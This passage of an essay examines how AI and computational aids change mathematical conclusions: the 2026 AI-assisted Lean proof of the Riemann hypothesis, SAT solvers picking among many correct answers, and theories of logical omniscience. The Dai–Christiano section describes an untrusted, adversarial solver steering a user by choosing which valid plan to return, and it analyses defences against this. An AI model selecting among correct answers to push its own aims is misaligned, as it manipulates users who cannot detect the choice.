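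Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The proofs can come from a careless student or an opaque language model, because the kernel rejects bad ones. Some SAT solvers similarly supply certificates that let others check their answers. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-color proof that another checker, Coq, accepts, so anyone who doubts the program used in the original proof can now check a far smaller one.

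Readers therefore need to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, instead of whoever or whatever found the proof. Kernels do have bugs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the usual precaution is to run several kernels written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and the third treats equivalent objects as equal once one decides to ignore the difference between them.

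Lean's rules and axioms are together somewhat stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent after adding, for every whole number n, the assumption that n *inaccessible cardinals* exist. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean can therefore be used to prove that ZFC is consistent, so it is not a conservative extension of ZFC. Most set theorists regard the extra assumption as mild, but a mathematician who accepts only ZFC could reasonably ask whether a given Lean proof depends on it.

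A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, even if the proof uses something beyond ZFC. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true if and only if, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Anyone can check a given n by a finite calculation, so Hilbert's argument about finitary laws applies.

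### The proof of November 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros. The positions of the zeros determine how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

AI systems reached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that a staff member had told its model Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude instead raised the proven share of zeros that obey it to 67.2%, from the 41.6% reached by decades of human work. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from such methods to the full hypothesis. On October 6 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that all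 the zeros are at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on November 20. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's account of who did what. The work started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about function fields, a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses differentiation to count how many times a function vanishes at a point, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge combined two ideas from a toy problem and guided the work to a comparable situation for the primes, where a chain of "theta lifts" (transformations between families of highly symmetric functions) could replace repeated vanishing.

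Claude then suggested a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of primes and their powers up to X, so a thousand lifts for a count up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he had described them from a machine-written summary. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

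Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people rebuilt the files without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

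The checkers paid particular attention to the statement because, as the first Hindustan Times report on Alpöge's note pointed out, Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file but not that the claim is the famous problem. Mathlib already contained a definition of the problem, and two comparison tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that definition before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

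Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove that a checker for its own full logic will never accept a proof of 0 = 1, unless that logic is inconsistent. So such a guarantee either assumes that the logic is consistent or covers only whether the checker follows the logic's rules.

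On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting unused material, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this would have removed only about 8%. Sernau instead had the definitions written out in full, which exposed repetition that the division into files had hidden. He then looked for simplifications across the resulting long proof and condensed it with new definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original takes 21 hours to build on a powerful server, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary machine.

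### After 167 years of trying

Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years without proving it. A crude way to estimate how much longer they would have needed without aid is to treat November 2026 as a random moment in the time the problem would have stayed open. On that assumption, the chance that it would have stayed open for at least another t years is 167/(167 + t), which gives even odds of another 167 years or more. The formula leaves out everything known about number theory, including the fact that far more people work on it now than in 1859.

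It also leaves out Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had spent almost 12 years on a proof without AI. His draft, of more than 900 pages, became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not ready for submission. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If the draft is correct, AI saved very little time on the theorem itself, and without AI the proof would have been completely different.

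The size of the shift also depends on what counts as an answer. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, partly because computers had confirmed it for more than 12 trillion zeros. If they put its probability at 97%, the proof moved their opinion by 0.03. If only a proof counts, the shift is 1 over any period before the first human proof, as it was for Boolos's inference. The second measure matters more to number theorists, who had proved large parts of their subject by assuming a generalized form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that form for the functions used to study primes in arithmetic progressions, so many of those results no longer need the assumption.

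### Results that reversed expectations

The aid confirmed what people expected about the Riemann hypothesis, but other results of 2026 contradicted expectations. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Faster methods followed from 1960 onward, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n, which mathematicians had conjectured to be the limit since 1971. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps. In a note that month, Harvey wrote that people had widely believed the old bound to be the best possible.

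The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that, for polyhedra in many dimensions, the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) reported OpenAI's disproof, which Lean has checked. The conjecture mattered because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, moves from corner to corner along edges. The disproof means that on some polyhedra, no rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee a short path from every starting corner.

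In July Alpöge and Claude also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and states that polynomial maps of a certain kind always have polynomial inverses. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that Alpöge posted the counterexample as a formula on social media. Readers don't have to trust whoever found the formula, because they can check that the map meets the conjecture's condition and sends two different inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse.

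These aids overturned answers that many experts held, which looks like a large departure from U by the same-endpoint test. But no one had proved that n log n was the limit, so the new algorithms contradict no theorem. They follow from axioms that the people who believed in the limit already accepted. The case resembles the calculator that corrects someone who always forgets to carry, because mathematicians share a method for settling such questions. People have also overturned each other's expectations without computers. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he expected n² to be the limit for multiplication, and within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in the audience, had found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps. If upsetting expectations were enough reason to object to the 2026 algorithms, it would also be enough reason to object to Karatsuba's.

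This defense works only for statements that the axioms settle. If the axioms of ZFC are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Someone who persuades mathematicians to adopt a new axiom that settles it has therefore done more than work out the consequences of existing ones. Even in ordinary number theory, a proof can rely on extra axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an extension of Alpöge's method that the company Axiom Math announced on November 29. The files build correctly but use three added axioms, which stand for published theorems that nobody has yet written in Lean. Until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the checker shows only that the result follows if the axioms are true.

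### What the axioms do not settle

The axioms determine whether a provable statement is true, but not which statements anyone tries to prove. In September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the Millennium Prize problem about these equations allows such a force. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved breakdown with no force at all, which Understanding AI calls the stronger result. Both results are theorems, but people and their tools chose which one to pursue. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. That collection depends on which problems the company gave its models and which ones the models could solve, much as the engineer's collection of theorems depended on having a shortcut only for proofs of cheapness.

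Definitions can also influence later work. Lean's functions need a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. This causes no contradiction, but someone who forgets the convention can state a theorem that means less than it seems to. Before the certification, Maynard warned that people have to be a little careful that a Lean proof establishes what they want it to. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was safe because people had written it in advance. But Alpöge's files also build a great deal of established theory that Mathlib lacked, and number theorists who reuse them will adopt Claude's choices about how to set it out.

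Once a theorem has several proofs, mathematicians have to decide which one to learn and teach. The 76,000-line proof drops a line of argument connected with Vandiver's conjecture, and Masullo's draft takes an entirely different approach. Tools can also help people find approaches that no one had considered. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method new to mathematicians, and that experts think the method may have other uses.

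Most of the mathematicians who spoke about these results in 2026 cared more about understanding them than about whether they were true. "We just don't know what the proof is", said Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had helped to verify the Riemann proof, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. His Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating had found mostly familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof but, at first glance, "completely different ingredients" in the Riemann proof. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that mathematicians would need years to understand how to apply it. Conrad was angrier, and called it "completely outrageous" to release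 a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia made a similar point about the Jacobian conjecture in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, where he imagines Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that states only that cancer can be cured. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, who like Tao holds a Fields Medal, worries that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding. Tao is more excited about the opportunities in the same article.

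The order of events matters here, though it doesn't for theorems. A mathematician who builds a new theory to attack an open problem has a strong incentive to finish it, and loses part of that incentive once someone else has the answer. People may still develop the same theories while trying to explain the machine's proof, but AI is helping with the explaining too. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes an incomplete 265-page account that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein sets out the main argument in 15 steps, and one central idea is to construct objects divisible by so much that they conflict with a limit on their size, just as a positive whole number below 1,000 can't be a multiple of 1,000. Other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also largely with AI.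 Once someone formalizes such an account, Lean can check every inference in it, but not whether it has picked out the idea that matters.

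## A SAT solver that may choose among right answers

The question of whether a theorem holds has one correct answer, because a theorem and its negation cannot both be true. Many practical questions have several correct answers, and whoever supplies an answer chooses which one the questioner gets. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is useful for studying this choice because its correct answers can be counted.

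A SAT problem is a formula whose variables are each true or false. It is usually a list of *clauses*, each of which lists alternatives and is true if at least one of them holds. An assignment of true or false to the variables *satisfies* the formula if it makes every clause true. A SAT solver either returns a satisfying assignment or reports that none exists. If a computer can quickly check proposed solutions to a problem, it can translate that problem into SAT, so engineers use these solvers for tasks as different as verifying chips and scheduling.

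The formula (x or y) and (not-x or z) could describe someone with a job offer abroad, where x means that they take the job, y that they keep their flat, and z that they learn the language. The first clause requires them to take the job, keep the flat, or both. The second requires them to learn the language if they take the job. If x is true, z must be true and y can be either. If x is false, y must be true and z can be either. The satisfying assignments, written in the order x, y, z with 1 for true and 0 for false, are 010, 011, 101 and 111.

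Picking one of four solutions takes two yes-or-no decisions, so the solver's reply can carry up to two bits of information that the formula did not fix. With N solutions, it can carry up to log2 N bits, which is zero for a single solution and about 20 for a million. In the example, the reply determines whether the person moves abroad, which the formula left open.

### One answer or very many

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses SAT solvers to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. It also shows that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Each number gets a variable for its group, and each triple gets two clauses, one preventing all three numbers from being in the first group and the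 other preventing all three from being in the second.

For 7,825 the only correct answer is "no". Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting it into the clauses, but a bare "no" gives them nothing to check, so solvers record their reasoning as a certificate for a separate program to check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) notes that some unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short proof of unsatisfiability. The certificate for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate it in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in about 16,000.

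They had split the problem into a million subproblems. The certificate covers the steps that simplified the original formula, a refutation of every subproblem, and a proof that the subproblems together include every possible division. It does not cover the translation of the question into clauses, but the program that did this has only 19 lines, so a person can read it. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues then rechecked the proof, apart from the simplification steps, with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) extended the check to the simplification steps. The solver could have produced a different certificate, but the answer would have been "no" with any valid one.

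The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided correctly in at least 2^1567 ways, a number with 472 digits. Heule and colleagues found an assignment that satisfies every clause while placing only 4,925 of the 6,492 numbers that occur in triples, so each of the other 1,567 can go in either group. A solver's choice among the correct divisions can therefore carry at least 1,567 bits of information.

Once one group is designated the first, 2,304 of the numbers are in the same group in every solution. In particular, 5,180 and 5,865 are always together in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are always together in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 cannot go in either group.

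Someone who only wants to know whether a division exists learns the same thing from any solution. The solver's choice matters only if the division will be used for something that depends on which one the solver found.

### Dai and Christiano on an untrusted solver

In the exchange about the toaster, Dai argued that an AI could safely use a SAT solver for certain purposes because it can verify the solver's answers. Christiano replied that satisfying assignments from an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything". Dai asked whether one could at least use them to break encryption.

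Verification rules out wrong answers no matter who produced them. But it covers only the clauses the user wrote down, and someone who asks for a plan or a design seldom writes down everything they care about. If a million plans meet the stated requirements, an adversary can choose among them by its own criteria, and any plan it chooses will pass the user's check. Christiano was worried about this problem, which a better checker would not solve.

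Code-breaking avoids the problem because it usually has only one answer. Suppose a key is 128 bits long, and the codebreaker has 256 bits of a message in both plain and coded form. A wrong key has about one chance in 2^256 of matching the message, and there are about 2^128 wrong keys, so the expected number of wrong keys that match is about 2^-128. The solver can return the right key or nothing. If the codebreaker had only 100 bits of the message, about 2^28 wrong keys, or 268 million, would match, and the solver could return any of them instead of the right one.

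Christiano's statement is therefore too strong, although an adversary can still influence a codebreaker by answering some requests and not others. It is closer to true for planning and design problems, which usually have many solutions and are what most people would want a powerful solver for. Dai's "certain purposes" are those for which every correct answer would lead the user to do the same thing.

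### Ties in schools and hospitals

A solver's choice can matter even when nobody intends anything by it. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. There are four ways to fill the school: the twins with any one of the other three, or those three without the twins. The researchers gave the problem to Gurobi and CPLEX, two commercial solvers for integer programming, which is related to SAT but looks for the best solution. With their default settings, both solvers always left out the twins, whatever order the researchers entered the applicants in.

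Kidney exchanges have the same problem with more at stake. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such patient, and programs search for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) write in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* that the choice of which pairs to include is "left up to the whims of solvers". The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes a study showing that a general-purpose solver is more likely to return some optimal solutions than others.

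Chang and colleagues propose a lottery over the optimal solutions. When they simulated an exchange over time, optimizing for fairness could shorten waits. Shuffling the pairs before each run did about as well, though it would not have helped the twins.

### Asking for the first solution

One way to leave a solver with only one right answer is to ask for the first solution in a fixed order. Petkovska, Mishchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Generation of Lexicographic Satisfiable Assignments*, treat each assignment as a binary number and ask for the smallest that satisfies the formula. The result depends only on the formula's meaning and the order of its variables, so any correct solver will give the same one.

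An ordinary solver can find it by answering a series of questions. For the job offer, with the variables in the order x, y, z, the user first asks whether there is a solution with x false. There is, so x is set to false. The user then asks whether y can be false too. The first clause would fail, so y is set to true. Finally, the user asks whether z can be false. It can, so the solution is 010 and the person stays at home.

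This takes up to one question per variable, but Petkovska and colleagues reduced the number of questions by fixing several variables at a time. According to *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026), finding the first solution is as hard as any search problem that a computer could solve quickly if it could consult a SAT solver along the way.

Checking also becomes harder. Confirming that 010 comes first means confirming that nothing earlier works, and for a large formula this may need a certificate like the one for 7,825. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, explain that changing the order is unlikely to help. If any rule picked out one solution of every satisfiable formula and made that choice quick to check, a hierarchy of problems that researchers believe get harder at each level would collapse to its lower levels. They showed that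 the hierarchy would also collapse if checking the choice required questioning an untrusted prover over a fixed number of rounds. A prover can convince the checker that a solution comes first, but the known method needs more rounds as the formula grows.

The user also chooses the order of the variables. If y comes before x, the first solution has y false, which forces x and z to be true, and the person goes abroad. The user then makes the choice instead of the solver, probably without realizing that the order determines the answer.

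### Drawing a solution at random

A solver can instead sample uniformly, giving each of the N solutions a probability of 1/N. Practical programs often aim for a weaker guarantee. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) defines an almost-uniform generator as one that keeps every probability within a factor of 1 + ε of 1/N. With four solutions and ε = 0.1, each would have a probability between about 22.7% and 27.5%.

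If the solver is untrusted, the randomness has to come from the user. *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) provided a way to supply it, while showing that the difficulty of SAT does not come only from formulas having many solutions. The method adds random constraints to reduce a formula with many solutions to one with a single solution. In a common version, the user picks a random set of variables and tosses a coin to decide whether an even or an odd number of them must be true. Each solution has a one-in-two chance of meeting such a constraint, so of N solutions, k constraints leave N/2^k on average.

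For the job offer, requiring an even number of y and z to be true leaves 011 and 111. Also requiring an odd number of x and y to be true leaves only 011. When 2^k is between two and four times N, the probability that exactly one solution remains is at least one in eight, and no solution is more than twice as likely as another to be the only one left. The user does not know N, so they try different values of k. They can confirm that only one solution remains by adding a clause that excludes it and asking for a certificate that there are no others.

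Valiant and Vazirani saw their result as support for the belief, important in cryptography, that some problems have unique solutions that are hard to find. Dai's codebreaker would face such a problem.

Samplers designed to be uniform often aren't. Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, and only UniGen3 passed all five. SPUR failed four, although its designers had given theoretical guarantees and other researchers had used it as a standard for judging samplers. UniGen3 is slowed down by the random constraints it adds, which grow with the square of the number of variables. The most direct test compares how often each solution appears. It needs a sample at least five times as large as the number of solutions, which is infeasible when there are 2^1567 solutions. Other tests check a summary of the sample, such as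 whether y is true in three quarters of the solutions sampled for the job offer.

Even a perfect sampler can give people unequal chances. If the school draws one of its four solutions at random, the twins get in 75% of the time and each of the others 50%. Demeulemeester and colleagues equalize the odds by choosing the three single applicants 40% of the time and each of the other solutions 20% of the time, so each child gets in 60% of the time. They also consider drawing a random order of applicants and admitting each in turn if some optimal solution still allows it. This takes about as long as finding a single solution. If the twins count as one entry in that order, they get in half the time.

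The odds also depend on how the user writes the formula. Suppose the person adds a variable w for whether they would live in the capital, which can be true only if they take the job. Each solution in which they go abroad now splits into two, so there are four of those and still two in which they stay. The chance of drawing a solution in which they go abroad rises from one half to two thirds, although the job is no more attractive than before.

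### What would the person have found alone?

People also search in an arbitrary order. Someone planning a move tries the options that come to mind first, and may stop at one that works. Suppose this person first thinks of staying, and settles for it, in 80 of 100 imagined reruns. Uniform sampling changes the odds from 80/20 to 50/50, a distance of 0.3 on the question of the job. Asking for the first solution in the order x, y, z makes staying certain, a distance of 0.2. Neither is a pure speed-up by the same-endpoint test, even though both remove the solver's freedom.

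The order in which a person thinks of solutions has some merit because it may reflect a preference they never wrote into the formula. They may think of staying first because they would rather stay, or only because they happened to talk to a homesick friend that morning. With ample time they could list all four solutions and compare them, so a solver that returned the whole list would be closer to neutral than one that returned a single solution drawn fairly at random.

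Nobody could list 2^1567 solutions, and a person working alone on a formula of that size would probably not find even one. The unaided endpoint is therefore "no answer", as it was for Boolos's inference. A conservative extension could fill that gap in only one way, but a solver can fill it in any of N ways, and the unaided endpoint gives no reason to prefer one of them. An aid can therefore supply a missing answer without making a mistake or contradicting anything the person believed, and still determine what they conclude. In the job offer example, 011 and 111 both satisfy every clause and differ only in whether the person takes the job.

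## The ideal reasoner who already knows every consequence

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner would have no use for a SAT solver, because it would already know every satisfying assignment of a formula. Many theories in philosophy, economics and AI include this assumption, usually as a side effect of a convenient model of knowledge or probability. The assumption removes the distinction between speeding up a deliberation and changing its conclusion.

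### Where omniscience comes from

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka modeled knowledge in 1962 with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. In his account, a person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with their information. Suppose a detective knows that either the cook or the gardener took the silver, and that the cook was away. The gardener took it in every world compatible with these two facts, so the detective knows the gardener took it.

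The same reasoning applies to a conclusion that takes a million steps to derive, since it too is true in every world where the premises are true. The model doesn't represent the steps. As *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes, it treats everyone as a perfect reasoner. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so the model implies that Francis Guthrie already knew the four-color theorem when he asked about it in 1852.

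Probability theory has the same effect. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it could not have been false, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who follows the rule must then be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

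The usual argument for following the rules is that people who break them will accept bets that together lose money in every possible world. Suppose the digit is a 7, and someone who gives this a probability of 10% charges 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The seller thinks this is a good price, but loses 80 cents in every possible world. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that the buyer only needs to know one logical fact that the seller does not.

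### A calculator with nothing to do

When a reasoner learns Y, its probability for X changes from P(X) to P(X and Y)/P(Y). Suppose a logically omniscient reasoner uses a calculator to find that 347 × 829 = 287,663. It already gave this a probability of 1, so P(Y) is 1, P(X and Y) equals P(X), and its probability for X doesn't change. Proofs and certificates don't change its probabilities either. Rewording a question also has no effect, because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds and so have the same probability, although real people often answer reworded questions differently.

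A and U are therefore equal, and the reasoner has already reached U before it picks up the calculator. The calculator passes the same-endpoint test but saves no time. The misprinted table of logarithms also passes, because the reasoner already knows the correct values and learns only that the printer made a mistake. The test therefore cannot help anyone choose between the two aids.

This collapse affects aids that compute or present information, but not aids that supply evidence. A logically omniscient reasoner can still learn from a map where the streets are. If a calculator wrongly shows 287,633, the reasoner learns that the calculator is broken. The reasoner could also learn something from an argument for a new axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis.

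### A distant digit of pi

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi and supposes that most readers will give each digit a probability of about 1/10. This answer breaks the rules of probability, which require a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. But it seems the only sensible answer for someone who cannot do the computation and has no reason to favor any digit.

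Suppose a trustworthy machine now reports that the digit is a 7. The person's probability for 7 rises from 0.1 to 1, and the probability for each other digit falls from 0.1 to 0. Lifting a cup to look at a ten-sided die would have the same effect. The one difference, as an early draft of *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out, is that a person could in principle have worked out the digit by thinking in a dark room, but not how the die had landed. Christiano likewise treats the results of very large computations as empirical facts.

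The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone. Chess was one of his examples. The rules determine whether a position is a win, but a program's estimate of its chances of winning changes as it searches further ahead.

We can also put a price on thinking in the digit example. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) begins with the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If the prize for naming the digit is $10, a guess is worth $1 on average and the computed answer is worth $10. The computation is therefore worth up to $9, the same as a look under the cup.

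This produces a second collapse, opposite to the first. If the baseline is what a limited reasoner believes now, no useful aid is a pure speed-up, because a computation that would leave all of their beliefs unchanged, whatever its result, could not improve any of their decisions. A machine that correctly reports a 7 moves the person's present beliefs by 0.9, the same amount as a machine that wrongly reports a 3.

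To tell the two machines apart, we need a baseline somewhere between what the reasoner believes now and everything that follows from those beliefs. Even years of careful work may not provide a good baseline. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi that he had calculated by hand. He had made a mistake at the 528th place, and nobody found the error until D. F. Ferguson recalculated the digits in the 1940s.

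### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Hacking's solution was to consider only the worlds that are *personally possible* for someone, meaning those they have not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A set of bets counts against them only if it loses in every one of these worlds. Selling the ticket for 20 cents is then not irrational for a seller who has not computed the digit, because they have not ruled out the worlds in which it is a 3. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops this solution in detail.

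Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that their train will be late and a 10% chance that their bus will be. They give a 20% probability to the statement "the train and the bus will not both be on time". This statement is true exactly when at least one of the two is late, but the person has not noticed. Until they notice, all eight ways of making the three statements true or false are personally possible, so any three probabilities are acceptable.

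Noticing the connection rules out four of the eight worlds. The third probability must now be at most 40% and at least 30%, since a late train is enough to make the statement true. If the person then learns that the train and the bus are never late on the same day, this rules out one more world, and the probability must be exactly 40%. In Pettigrew's model, the logical insight and the observation both work by removing worlds.

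The model also does not distinguish working something out from being told it. Pettigrew's examples of logical learning include filling in a truth table and taking a tutor's word for a theorem. He suggests we might count a world as ruled out only if the process that removed it is reliable, meaning it seldom removes the actual world. This would exclude the misprinted table, but not a tutor who tells only truths and chooses which ones to tell.

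### Words, access and awareness

Robert Stalnaker defended the possible-worlds account by questioning the evidence against it. As Schwarz explains in *Logical omniscience*, we observe only what people say and do, not that they are less than certain of a necessary truth, and what they say may be about words. Someone outdoors in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius and still say that they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, so the person is missing a fact about the Fahrenheit scale.

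On this reading, a calculator works like a dictionary. It shows the user that "347 × 829" and "287,663" are names for the same number, which is a fact about notation. The calculator would then supply evidence, and even someone who knew everything about numbers could find it useful.

Schwarz doubts that this covers the hard cases. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For example, 57 is 5 × 10 + 7, or 5 × 9 + (5 + 7). The first part is always divisible by 3, so whether the whole number is depends on 5 + 7. She already knew every fact he used, including the facts about words. Similarly, a poor chess player can know how every piece moves and still overlook a checkmate in two moves.

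Some philosophers explain such cases with *impossible worlds*, in which logical falsehoods are true. On this view, the chess player gives some probability to a world in which the move is safe. Schwarz asks what that world could be like, and whether the opponent's bishop is unable to move there. Another problem is that if every impossible world counts, any probabilities are acceptable, as they were for the train and the bus before the person noticed the connection, and a proof no longer gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

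In Schwarz's view, the chess player's problem is one of access. The player has the information but has not put it into a form they can act on. David Lewis proposed in 1982 that people keep information in separate fragments, but Schwarz objects that the models he knows of do not explain why someone can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. I think Schwarz is right that the problem is access, and this fits what Larkin and Simon found about diagrams. But to predict which conclusions an aid to access will lead someone to draw, we would need to know how that person stores and retrieves information, which logic alone does not describe.

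Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern limited omniscience to one kind of knowledge. In their models, *implicit* knowledge includes every consequence of what a person knows, as in Hintikka's account. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) summarizes their definition of *explicit* knowledge as implicit knowledge of which the person is also aware. A pure speed-up is then easy to define as an aid that makes someone aware of more sentences without changing their implicit knowledge.

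Awareness is hard to define. If it means only having a sentence in mind, then asking someone whether the 10^100th digit is a 7 would give them the answer whenever it is a 7, because the question makes them aware of a sentence that already follows from what they know. Fagin and Halpern allowed other readings, such as being able to work out within a given time whether the sentence is true. That is more plausible, but someone still has to choose the time limit, and the model was supposed to help with that choice.

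### A market in theorems

In the final version of *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues ask what probabilities a computer should give to statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. A *deductive process* supplies the computer with proofs. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The computer's probability for a statement is the price at which it must buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true.

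The traders are programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on. A market that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

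Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce a logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders to a single combined trader, then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Such prices exist because every trader's orders must vary smoothly with the price. If a trader buys at 30 cents and sells at 70, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

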